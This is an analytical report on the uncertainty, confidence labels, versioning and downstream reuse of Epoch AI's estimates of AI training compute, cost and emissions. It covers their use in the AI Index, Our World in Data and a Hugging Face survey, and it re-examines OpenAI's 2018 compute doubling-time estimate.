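| Label | Margin either way | Range for a recorded 10^24 FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | about 3× | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24 | Developer reported everything, or everything except utilization |
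| Likely | 10× | 10^23 to 10^25 | Number format also unknown |
| Speculative | about 31× | 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.2 × 10^25 | Chips and training time come from guesses or secondhand reports |

To choose a label, staff ask which parts of the estimate are uncertain and by how much. A missing utilization rate adds little uncertainty, since the usual range of 30–50% spans a factor of only 1.7. MedBERT's missing number format could shift its compute estimate by a factor of four, so Epoch AI uses the model as an example of the Likely label. GPT-4 is an example of Speculative, because its compute estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. By the same reasoning, ImageGPT would probably be Likely, and that label's margin of 10× would cover all the operation counts above.

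The database's confidence label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects the most uncertain of the values an entry contains. About 95% of entries have a label but only 38% have a compute value, so in many entries "Confident" can only describe the size of the model or its dataset.

The database's confidence label does not cover cost. Llama 2-70B is labeled "Confident", and the database lists its training cost as $1,102,561.19. Cottier and colleagues calculated an interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for Nvidia chips, so the cost could be from about $0.3 million to $4.4 million.

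For GPT-4 the mismatch is reversed. Cottier and colleagues' interval of $12 million to $160 million is much narrower than the label's margin of 31×, although the cost depends on the same reports about chips and training time. Either the label is very cautious for this model or the cost interval is too narrow. The second seems at least as likely, because the study used the same relative interval for every model trained on Nvidia chips.

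The meaning of the labels has also changed. In the 2024 guide, "Confident" meant that the inputs came from the developer or another relevant source and needed no significant assumptions, and the other labels described progressively weaker evidence. Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90% intervals in June 2024. A researcher who applies the current margins to an older download may be using margins that the person who chose the label did not intend.

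### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The method works backward from the known relationship between compute and performance. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examines 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and finds that performance rises fairly smoothly with compute, consistent with an S-curve that climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum.

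To estimate a new model's training compute from its benchmark scores, an analyst fits an S-curve for each benchmark to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. The analyst then repeats the fit with some scores held out to see whether the estimates are stable, and combines the estimates with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

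Suppose that a multiple-choice test with four options has this curve, where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute:

score = 25% + 75% ÷ (1 + e^(−2(x − 24)))

Solving for x gives:

x = 24 + ½ ln((score − 25%) ÷ (100% − score))

The estimate is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that scores 60% and 9.7 × 10^23, or 13% more, for one that scores 62%. Near the top of the scale, a two-point difference almost doubles the estimate, from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 95% to 3.9 × 10^25 at 97%. A small change in how someone ran the test could have that effect, which is one reason to combine many benchmarks.

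Efficiency is a harder problem. If a developer finds a way to get the same score from less compute, the curve will overestimate the compute used. Epoch AI suggests fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curve to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

A public notebook, Compute Estimation from Benchmark Scores, demonstrates the whole procedure, so anyone can choose different benchmarks or comparison models and see how much the result changes.

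Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute. The analyst produced the values from a curve relating scores to compute, so they already lie close to it and would make the relationship look tighter than it is. Using the estimates to study training efficiency creates a similar problem, since the method assumes an efficiency to calculate the compute.

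Researchers can remove the inferred values by filtering on the estimation method, if their file has that column. For data analysis, Epoch AI recommends the notable models, a subset chosen for influence, use or cost. But DataHub, which hosts copies of public datasets, lists no estimation-method column in its copy of the notable-models file from 19 March 2026. The file with all models has that column. A researcher using the smaller file would have to match the two files by model name or read the notes one by one.

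### Which changes leave a record

The database's changelog has three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, all about the documentation or how the website presents the data. For example, Epoch AI records that it redefined the confidence labels. The changelog does not list any model whose compute or cost Epoch AI has revised.

Each row in the full file has a "last modified" date, which someone with an old copy can use to find the rows that have changed since. The old copy is needed to see the earlier values, because the date shows only that something in the row changed.

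The meaning of a column can also change. In the 2024 guide, the cost field held the developer's own figure if there was one and an estimate otherwise, in 2020 dollars. It now holds an estimate of amortized hardware and energy cost in 2023 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 18% between those years, but the change of method could have a much larger effect. For OPT-175B, the amortized estimate is 65% below the figure from Meta's logbook.

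The definition of a "frontier" model is the most confusing case. In January and April 2025 Epoch AI defined frontier models as those in the top five by training compute at release. On 2 May 2025 it recorded in the changelog that the criterion "was clarified", but gave neither the old wording nor the new. By September 2025 *Data on AI Models*, the main page of the database, used the top ten as the criterion, and it still did in July 2026. Yet in late November 2026 the page that defines the fields and the download page both used the top five.

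The top-five definition is therefore the latest one published, and it appears beside the files. The files may not follow it, though, because its wording matches the version from before May 2025 and may be old text that nobody updated.

If several of the models flagged in the file ranked sixth to tenth when they were released, the column uses a top-ten cutoff.

The difference matters to anyone extending the cost study, because Cottier and colleagues used the top ten. Even with a fixed definition, the list can change. When Epoch AI adds an older model or raises its compute estimate, later models that used less compute can move down a place in the ranking, and some may drop out of the frontier group years after their release.

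The citation threshold for notable models also differs between pages, from over 1,000 on the main page to over 5,000 on Epoch AI's inclusion page. Citation counts update every month, so a model can become notable without any change to its training.

### Old versions and corrections

Epoch AI does not appear to offer a public archive of earlier versions of its database. In late November 2026 the download page had four files, updated between 16 and 24 November, and no older ones. Scripts load the data from a single undated address, where each daily update replaces the last. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the database's documentation, suggests a citation with the date of access but no version number, so a reader who follows it later will find different data.

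Older versions of the database probably exist, since a script saved the full table to Epoch AI's Google Drive on the first of every month, according to the 2024 guide. DataHub's copy from March 2026 is public, but it is a poor substitute for an official archive. It lists the full file as having about 21,600 rows, roughly six times the number of models, probably because the count includes line breaks inside long notes and abstracts.

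Readers who find a mistake can email Epoch AI. According to the 2024 guide, staff at that time compared the existing value with the proposed one and updated the cell. If they had no better figure, they marked the entry "Wrong", which removed it from the view of notable models. New submissions from outsiders were labeled "Unverified" until the database manager reviewed them.

That review was a plausibility check. The guide told reviewers to check whether a model was much larger than its peers or used far more compute than others from the same year, and did not expect them to redo all the work. This would catch a misplaced decimal point but probably miss a wrong number format, which might change the result by a factor of four and still leave it looking reasonable.

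### One set of cost factors in two datasets

Epoch AI also keeps a database of GPU clusters, the large groups of chips that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) credits its cost method to earlier work by Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman, two of the authors of the training cost study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper based on the cluster data, uses the same formula. For a cluster with one type of chip and no published total cost, it is:

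cluster cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first two factors are the allowances for servers and networking from the training cost study. The third is a 15% discount, because large buyers often negotiate a lower price. The training cost formula doesn't include this discount, so for 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, it gives a purchase cost of $504 million, compared with $429 million from the cluster formula.

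An error in a shared factor would affect both datasets. If networking made up 10% of a cluster's cost instead of the assumed 19%, the right factor would be 1.11, and every hardware cost calculated with 1.23 would be about 11% too high. Agreement between the cost of a training run and the cost of the cluster it ran on is therefore weak evidence that either is correct, because both would be wrong by the same proportion.

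Electricity estimates overlap in the same way. Both databases multiply chip power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, a ratio Epoch AI took from Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server. For cooling and other overheads in 2023, however, the model database adds about 10% and the cluster database adds 14%.

Readers cannot reproduce some of the cluster data from the public file. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their values to one significant figure, which can shift a number by up to a third. It wants to protect its sources, after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Trusted researchers may get the full data on request.

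### Live data or numbered releases

Speed is the main argument for a live database. A journalist writing about a model released last week needs an entry now, and an annual edition would leave out most of the models people are asking about. Corrections also spread quickly, because everyone who loads the file after the next daily update gets the new value. A mistake in a numbered release stays there until the next one, and people may keep citing it even then.

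Because the database changes, the same script can give a different answer a month later without warning. If the estimated growth rate of training costs moves from 2.4 to 2.6 times a year, the cause could be new models, a corrected estimate or a new definition of "frontier". An analyst who has only the current file has to guess which one was responsible. Two numbered releases would let the analyst test each change separately.

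Epoch AI already keeps better records for some of its other data. It publishes its March and July 2026 surveys on AI use as separate files, and it lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, side by side. The changelog for its chip sales estimates includes actual values. In March 2026, for instance, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium2, an Amazon chip, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after accounting for Amazon's disclosures.

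A January 2026 entry in the same changelog describes a bug that made the code use higher Nvidia prices than staff had intended. Fixing it raised the estimate of H100 and H200 chips above what Nvidia appeared to have sold, so staff raised their price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. Someone comparing only the totals in two snapshots would miss that the price assumptions now depend partly on Nvidia's disclosed sales, which makes those sales a weaker check on the model.

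Epoch AI could keep updating the file daily and also publish a dated copy each month, with a short list of the values it had corrected and why. Storage is no obstacle, since DataHub's copy of the full file is 5.72 megabytes and a year of monthly copies would take up less than 70 megabytes. Writing the list would take more staff time, particularly for a database with thousands of entries, many with several estimated values.

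Until then, the licence allows researchers to publish their own snapshot with their results, as Cottier and colleagues did. It would help to save the documentation too, because the file does not include the definitions of "Confident" and "frontier" that applied when the snapshot was taken.

Public archives would also let anyone test the confidence labels. When a developer later discloses its training compute, Epoch AI can replace the estimate with the true figure, which removes the evidence of the estimate's error from the current file. With the old values, anyone could count how often the true figure fell within the stated margin and check whether the share was close to 90%.

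## How the AI Index, Our World in Data and Hugging Face reuse the estimates

Many readers see Epoch AI's estimates secondhand, in Stanford University's AI Index, on the website Our World in Data or in a survey on Hugging Face. Each publisher chooses which models to include, and some relabel the values or write a new description of the method. A reader who wants to reproduce a figure therefore has to retrace the publisher's steps as well as Epoch AI's.

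### Training costs in the AI Index

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the AI Index every year. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78,352,034, and its *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gave $79 million. Epoch AI staff did the analysis for both editions.

Both figures are cloud-price costs, which is why they are about double the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues calculated with the amortized method. Our World in Data uses the amortized series. A reader who looks up GPT-4 in both places could easily think two groups of researchers disagree, although both numbers come from Epoch AI.

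The small change from one edition to the next is harder to explain. These are the figures for some of the models that appear in both:

| Model | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $930 | $670 |
| RoBERTa Large | $160,018 | $160,000 |
| GPT-3 | $4,324,883 | $4 million |
| Llama 2-70B | $3,931,897 | $3 million |
| PaLM | $12,389,056 | $12 million |
| GPT-4 | $78,352,034 | $79 million |
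| Gemini Ultra | $191,400,000 | $192 million |

Rounding alone can't turn $78,352,034 into $79 million, so the underlying estimate must have risen by at least 0.2%. Gemini Ultra's estimate also rose slightly. Raising every cost by 0.25% would produce both new figures and leave those for RoBERTa, GPT-3 and PaLM unchanged. A revision to the price index that Epoch AI uses to adjust for inflation could have that effect. Stanford HAI notes in both editions that the costs are inflation-adjusted, but the descriptions of the method don't give the index or the base year.

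Inflation can't explain why the estimate for the Transformer, a 2017 model, fell by 28%. Meta disclosed that training Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 chip-hours, which helps narrow down why that model's estimate changed. The 2024 figure works out at $2.29 per chip-hour and the 2025 figure at no more than $2.03, so Epoch AI probably changed the rental price. However, if the 2025 chart cuts off decimals instead of rounding, the price may hardly have changed. Stanford HAI describes the 2025 figures as an update and refinement of the earlier ones but doesn't list the changes.

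Epoch AI also changed how it chose models. For the 2024 edition, it took models whose training compute was above the median for a two-year window around their release. Of these 138 models, 48 had enough information for a cost estimate. For the 2025 edition, it used models that were among the ten largest when released, as in its own cost study, and added the Transformer for context. Trend lines through all the costs in each edition therefore describe different groups of models.

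A reader could re-run most of this using Epoch AI's materials instead of Stanford's. Both appendices describe the rental price rule in words, and the rule matches Epoch AI's public code. The 2025 edition also refers readers to the paper by Cottier and colleagues. Readers would still need the exact data and code version behind each edition.

If the re-run gave $79 million, that would not independently support the estimate, because some of the same people worked on both the AI Index and the cost study. Cottier and his co-author Robi Rahman led the 2024 cost analysis for the AI Index, and AI Index staff members Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej co-authored the cost study. Cottier and colleagues also say in their web summary that the AI Index had already featured their cloud-price estimates.

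### A dated snapshot and changing model counts

The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no section on training cost, although the chapter included the estimates in the two previous editions. It still uses Epoch AI's data for the number, size and training compute of notable models. According to a footnote, the data snapshot is from 12 February 2026, and yearly counts may not match the previous edition because Epoch AI keeps adding new and older models.

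The differences are large. Both editions chart notable models by how developers released them, with these totals:

| Year of release | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |

Additions can explain the increases, but not the loss of 14 models from 2018. Epoch AI must have removed those models, given them another date or stopped counting them as notable. A higher citation threshold could have caused this, and Epoch AI's pages give two different thresholds.

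The changes also affect the finding in Stanford HAI's chapter that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98). The count for 2024 rose by 37 between the two editions. If the count for 2025 rises by even a tenth as much, the decline will disappear.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the full version of the same edition, links to a Google Drive folder with the public data behind its charts. Readers can use that data to redraw a chart or correct a copying error. To recount the models under another definition of "notable", they would need the February snapshot itself, with one row for each model. Epoch AI overwrites its public file every day and has no public archive, so readers can't find the snapshot from its date alone.

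The date of a snapshot also doesn't identify the version of the publication. According to the separate file for the research chapter, the annual water use of OpenAI's GPT-4o may exceed the drinking water needs of 12 million people. The figure in the opening pages of the full report is 1.2 million. One of the two has a misplaced decimal point, and a reader with only one file would not see the discrepancy.

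### Grok 4's carbon emissions

The AI Index still estimates the carbon emissions of training, which depend on many of the same inputs as cost. The 2026 edition's highest figure is 72,816 tons of CO2 equivalent for xAI's Grok 4, followed by 59,200 tons for Grok 3 and 8,930 tons for Llama 3.1-405B.

The passage on training emissions gives these totals without the chip-hours, power or electricity source behind them. The method in the 2025 edition was more explicit. Where developers had not published their emissions, Stanford HAI used an online calculator, which in essence multiplies three numbers:

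emissions = chip-hours × power per chip × CO2 per kilowatt-hour

The electricity mix depends on where the chips are. Stanford HAI chose the region from the team's location, which gives the wrong mix if a company based in California trains its model in Iowa. It also used Nvidia's A100 as a stand-in for newer chips such as the H100. An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts and an H100 of 700, so for a given number of H100-hours the swap would lower the estimate by 43%. Stanford HAI compared the calculator's results with emissions developers had reported and found them largely consistent.

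Stanford HAI probably calculated its totals for Grok 3 and Grok 4 by multiplying Epoch AI's chip-hours by a fixed rate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, and dividing the model's 72,816 tons by that number gives exactly 0.296 kilograms per chip-hour. At the same rate, Grok 3's 59,200 tons corresponds to exactly 200 million chip-hours.

Several pairs of inputs give 0.296. One is 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 0.37 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the average for US electricity. Another is the A100's 0.4 kilowatts and 0.74 kilograms, which would require a grid with about twice the average emissions. The first pair looks more plausible, but both fit the published total equally well.

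Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is twice as high, at about 150,000 tons. It also gives 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so the two estimates can be compared per chip-hour, using the more plausible pair for the AI Index:

| | AI Index (reconstructed) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per chip-hour | 0.80 kWh | 1.26 kWh |
| CO2 per kWh | 0.37 kg | 0.48 kg |
| CO2 per chip-hour | 0.30 kg | 0.61 kg |
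| Total | 72,816 tons | 150,000 tons |

On this reading, more than half of the gap comes from the electricity used per chip. An H100 alone draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so a figure of 0.8 kilowatts leaves very little for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI's figure of 1.26 kilowatts leaves ample room for them.

Ray Perrault, co-chair of the AI Index, has urged caution about the Grok estimates because they rely heavily on inputs inferred from public reporting. He also said that Epoch AI's estimate was much higher, at about 140,000 tons. The report's list of top takeaways, where most readers will see the estimate, gives 72,816 tons without the caution or Epoch AI's figure.

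If both estimates start from 246 million chip-hours, the difference between them understates the uncertainty. Epoch AI derived that number from what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4. If the true number is half as large, both emissions estimates would fall by half, and so would Epoch AI's cost estimate of $490 million for the run, which works out at about $2 per chip-hour.

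### Versions and checksums at Our World in Data

Our World in Data gives each version of a dataset its own date. The training cost series has two versions, dated 6 June 2024 and 22 October 2025. Each version's record contains the list of models, the source, the date of access and a checksum, which is a number that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single cost will almost certainly change the checksum, so a researcher can use it to confirm that two copies are identical.

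The two versions have different checksums, which shows that the data changed but not which values changed. Our World in Data first recorded the October version on 28 October 2025 without a checksum. A record from May 2026 includes one, but that checksum can't rule out changes to the data during the first few months.

The June 2024 version lists the 45 models from the first version of the paper by Cottier and colleagues. The October 2025 version lists 48, but only 23 names appear in both (24 if "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003)" are the same entry), so almost half of the original models are gone.

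The models missing from the newer version include OPT-175B and BLOOM, the only two for which Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with what the developers had reported. Anyone who starts from that version can't make the comparison.

Part of the turnover is deliberate. Flan-PaLM, U-PaLM and Minerva, which have all disappeared, are versions of Google's PaLM with extra training. A later analysis excluded such models, as the name of a results folder in Epoch AI's repository shows. Other changes probably come from the ranking. About half of the newcomers are pre-2024 models, such as AlphaGo Lee and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which may have pushed others out of the top ten.

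Our World in Data updated the numbers but did not fully update their description. Its October 2025 record still attributes the data to "Figure 1 of the paper" and cites the 2024 paper, which covers models only up to 2023. The data now include GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both from 2025, whose costs are not in that paper.

Epoch AI's repository may not contain all the results behind the estimates. The description in Epoch AI's *training cost trends* refers readers to results from 17 March 2025, but the October version of the chart data includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025. Unless someone updated the files later and kept the old folder name, the Behemoth estimate comes from a run that the description doesn't mention.

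Our World in Data labels its changes to this dataset "minor processing" and publishes the code that prepares its data, so anyone can check how it gets from Epoch AI's file to the chart. The code does not cover the cost calculation, which happens before these steps.

Archived pages make the older chart easy to cite. Our World in Data suggests a citation with the archive date and a permanent address, and the copy from 25 September 2025 still shows the first version of the data. By November 2026, the chart's ordinary address led instead to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), a general article about data, model size and compute that gives no training costs.

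### Two price indexes for one series

Both versions include the same note that the costs are in 2023 dollars, adjusted for inflation with the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks the prices households pay for goods and services. Our World in Data attributes this description to the data's producer, Epoch AI.

The repository contains a different index, in a file named PCU518210518210.csv that Epoch AI lists as the price index for the inflation adjustment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the prefix PCU for producer price indexes, which track the prices businesses receive for their output. 518210 is the industry code for data processing and hosting, which includes cloud computing.

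Either index is defensible. Adjusting by consumer prices shows how much ordinary purchasing power a developer gave up, while adjusting by hosting prices shows roughly how the cost changed relative to other computing services. But someone who uses consumer prices to undo an adjustment made with hosting prices will not recover the original dollars.

The choice of price index could change the result of the hand calculation for OPT-175B. That calculation raised the hardware cost of $553,000 by 18%, the rise in consumer prices from 2020 to 2023, and left the $42,000 for electricity unadjusted. The total of $695,000 matched the published $0.7 million. If, for example, hosting prices rose by only 5% over the same years, adjusting by them instead would give a hardware cost of $581,000 and a total of $623,000, which rounds to $0.6 million. The match was one reason to think that inflation explained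 the gap, but it is weaker evidence if Epoch AI's code never used consumer prices.

The growth rate is less sensitive to the choice of index. If one index rises 3% a year faster than the other, switching to it lowers a growth factor of 2.4 a year to about 2.3, well inside the published interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

Why the two descriptions differ is unclear. Epoch AI may have used consumer prices in the first version and switched before March 2025, in which case the note was once correct and Our World in Data carried it over. Or someone may have seen "inflation-adjusted" and assumed it meant consumer prices, the most familiar index. The repository's history could settle this, because it should show when the price index file first appeared.

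Our World in Data is more precise about inflation adjustment when it does the adjustment itself. For *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), it adjusts chip prices with the Consumer Price Index and lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics as a source next to Epoch AI. The training cost chart lists only Epoch AI, which suggests that Our World in Data received the values already adjusted.

Our World in Data also preserves more of the original detail in its chart of training compute. *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2025) colours each model according to whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it, and by which method. The "Cost" category covers models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from a known training budget. Researchers who study how cost depends on compute can use this category to exclude these models, since their compute values already assume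 such a relationship.

### Upper bounds in the Hugging Face survey

*AI's Never Just One Thing* (Jernite and Luccioni, 2026), a survey on Hugging Face, relies more on Epoch AI's vocabulary than on its numbers. Jernite and Luccioni estimate training costs for models of many sizes and purposes, from text recognition to general chatbots. They argue that most useful AI costs far less to train than the largest companies' models. To avoid favouring their own argument, they aim for upper bounds on the cost of open models.

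They borrow the labels Confident, Likely and Speculative from Epoch AI and say that their definitions may differ somewhat. In fact the difference is considerable. Epoch AI ties each label to a 90% interval around an estimate, whereas Jernite and Luccioni's labels describe how they obtained it:

- Confident means that the developer disclosed either a dollar amount or both the training time and the hardware.
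- Likely means that they took a Confident cost for a model with a similar architecture and scaled it by the amount of training data.
- Speculative covers estimates that need further steps, such as adjusting for a different number of parameters.

None of these comes with a margin of error. Applying Epoch AI's 10× margin to a Likely cost of $16 million would give a range of $1.6 million to $160 million, which Jernite and Luccioni never proposed. Their estimates are also meant to err on the high side, while Epoch AI's intervals are symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

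Jernite and Luccioni estimate that OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, cost $2.75 million to train. The estimate is easy to reproduce because the developers reported the training time and hardware. At the assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, it corresponds to 1.375 million H100-hours.

They then extend this to Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, by assuming the same cost per token:

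cost of Qwen3-32B = cost of OLMo 3.1 × (Qwen3-32B's tokens ÷ OLMo 3.1's tokens)

They estimate that Qwen3-32B cost $16 million to train, 5.8 times as much as OLMo 3.1. For models up to this size, they mention datasets of up to 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3-32B was trained on that many, the ratio implies about 6.2 trillion for OLMo 3.1.

Counting operations gives a rough check on the $16 million estimate. Six times 32 billion parameters times 36 trillion tokens is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 an hour, $16 million buys 8 million H100-hours, so the chips would have run at about 24% of their 16-bit peak, below Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%. At 40%, the same run would cost $9.7 million, so $16 million looks like a cautious estimate, at least with respect to utilization.

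Jernite and Luccioni are less cautious about price. They use Google Cloud's rate for a large reservation in the cheapest suitable region they could find, which lowers an estimate intended as an upper bound. They call the $2 rate current but don't give a date. According to SemiAnalysis, H100 rental prices rose by 40% in spring 2026. An increase of that size would raise the estimates to $3.85 million for OLMo 3.1 and $22.4 million for Qwen3-32B. A dated copy of the price list would show whether the $2 rate came from before or after the rise.

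Jernite and Luccioni then estimate the training cost of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, using Alibaba's published comparison of its training cost with that of Qwen3-32B. They scale the result to Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and get $1.3 million. Any error in the hourly price or in OLMo 3.1's training time affects all of these estimates. Under Jernite and Luccioni's own rules, an estimate that uses Alibaba's cost comparison is Speculative, yet they discuss Nemotron Nano as an example of a Likely one.

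The argument for treating such extrapolations as upper bounds is that other developers can copy the Confident models' public training code, so they should be at least as efficient. That is reasonable for a well-equipped company, but it doesn't apply to a developer with older chips or frequent crashes during training. Alibaba could have spent more per token than the Allen Institute for either reason.

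Readers could also miss the survey's choice of scope. For a model built by further training an existing one, the survey's charts show the total cost of every stage. The last stage of VibeThinker, a small model for coding and mathematics from the Chinese company Weibo, cost its developers $7,800. Adding $410,000 for the original base model and $25,000 for an intermediate stage brings the total to about $443,000, or 57 times as much. Jernite and Luccioni report both figures, and either is a legitimate answer to "What did VibeThinker cost?"

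The estimates leave out experiments, on the grounds that the main run makes up at least half of the computing cost wherever developers report the other computing costs. Reflection AI's Beam may be a counterexample, because its reinforcement learning may have taken more than twice as many chip-hours as its pretraining. The claim holds for Beam only if the "main run" includes both.

Jernite and Luccioni explain their assumptions in a card for each model, which readers open by clicking on a chart. This is more than most publishers offer, and enough to redo one estimate by hand. But the text mentions no code or data file, so changing the price from $2 to $3 for every model would mean going through the cards one at a time.

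For the most expensive closed models, the survey again cites Epoch AI, with figures of $218 million for Grok 3 and $334 million for GPT-4.5. If these figures come from Epoch AI's database, they are amortized costs, while the survey's figures for open models are mostly rental costs. The most expensive open model, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has an upper bound of $35 million, about a sixth of the figure for Grok 3. Costs based on cloud prices are about twice the amortized costs on average, so using rental prices for both models would bring the ratio closer to one twelfth.

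## Two early estimates that later researchers recalculated

Before Epoch AI began in 2021, researchers who wanted to know how much computing AI systems used had to collect the figures from papers one at a time. Two estimates from that period became well known, and both changed a great deal when other researchers recalculated them. OpenAI estimated how fast training compute was growing, and academic researchers estimated the energy, emissions and cost of an automated search for a better language model design.

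### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) charts the training compute of 15 well-known systems from 2012 to 2017. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind published in 2017. The line of best fit doubles every 3.4 months, or grows about 11.5-fold a year.

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the post's original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI's text now gives 3.4 months and two years. A 3.5-month doubling time would give a yearly factor of 10.8, so the change from 3.5 to 3.4 months makes little difference.

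Staff counted operations where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they estimated from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilization. They aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three and confirmed most of the estimates with the papers' authors. The two methods differ by 7% for AlexNet. The widest disagreement among the published examples is for an early architecture search, where one result is 1.4 times the other.

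The post has a chart but no table of the plotted values. It gives calculations for 11 of the 15 systems, in enough detail for readers to challenge specific assumptions. For instance, the estimate for Google's translation system includes a factor of about 32, because the production version used far more data than the one in the paper. Without that factor, the estimate would drop from 79 units on OpenAI's scale to 2.5.

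The four systems without a published calculation are GoogLeNet, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The last three are the most recent on the chart, and points at the end of a trend line strongly affect its slope. The 300,000-fold increase depends entirely on the value for AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts noted that OpenAI had published only some of its calculations, and did not verify them.

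### Why a larger dataset gave six months

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, in the dataset that later grew into Epoch AI's database. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or roughly fourfold a year. They made the dataset public and put the reasoning for each compute estimate in a note on its cell. They also re-ran their analysis for the years that OpenAI had covered:

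| Models and period | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Same period, without the largest models | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| All models, December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| All models, September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |

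The first row covers the same period as OpenAI's analysis but includes twice as many models, and its doubling time is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months. Extending the period to 2022 raises the doubling time to 5.7 months. The longer period therefore accounts for about 2.0 months of the 2.3-month difference, and the choice of models, together with any differences in the individual estimates, accounts for the other 0.3.

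Compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first part of the period and every 4.5 months in the second, so both parts grew faster than the whole, which a simple slowdown after 2017 can't explain. This is possible because the first trend line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much. A handful of very large runs near the end of 2017 probably pulled up the end of the first line, and the more ordinary models that followed started the second one lower. The estimated growth rate therefore depends on the period chosen partly because of outliers.

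Two versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, matter most here. In OpenAI's chart AlphaGo Zero comes near the end, where a high value makes the line steeper. In a series that starts in 2016 both come near the beginning and make it flatter. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at models that had set a record for compute since 2016, leaving out these two shortened the doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months and made the line fit much better. (Their text gives a one-year doubling time with the two models included, while their table gives 8.5 months.)

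Sevilla and colleagues prefer to explain the gap by splitting the data into two trends. They argue that in late 2015 a few companies began to spend far more than anyone else, and that OpenAI mixed those companies' large-scale models with ordinary ones. They write that either this split or the longer period is enough to explain the gap. Their table supports this claim for the longer period, but leaving out the large-scale models raises the estimate only to 4.5 months, about halfway from 3.4 to 5.7.

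The split also involves judgment, because Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that selected them. The exact threshold matters little, since two lower ones raised the doubling time for large-scale models only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. They still say they are not confident in the distinction, and anyone who rejects it can fit a single line to the public data.

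The intervals in the table are a reason not to call OpenAI's figure a mistake. The interval for 2012 to 2017 is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which contains both 3.4 and 5.7. Researchers could not have determined from the models available in 2018 which figure was closer to the long-run rate.

### AlphaGo Zero's changing value

Others had doubted the trend before 2022. Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added recent large models to OpenAI's chart and found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, on which the comparison relied.

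The estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute has since fallen by a factor of more than 200. The 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet that OpenAI reported implies at least 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A later table from Epoch AI, which runs to September 2025, lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. By that table, GPT-3 used almost 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and most of the pause that Lyzhov found disappears.

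Epoch AI's table gives no reason for the lower value. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and the lower value may leave out the computing for those games, which would make it far lower than an estimate that includes it. Either definition could be useful, but the estimates in a trend line should all use the same one.

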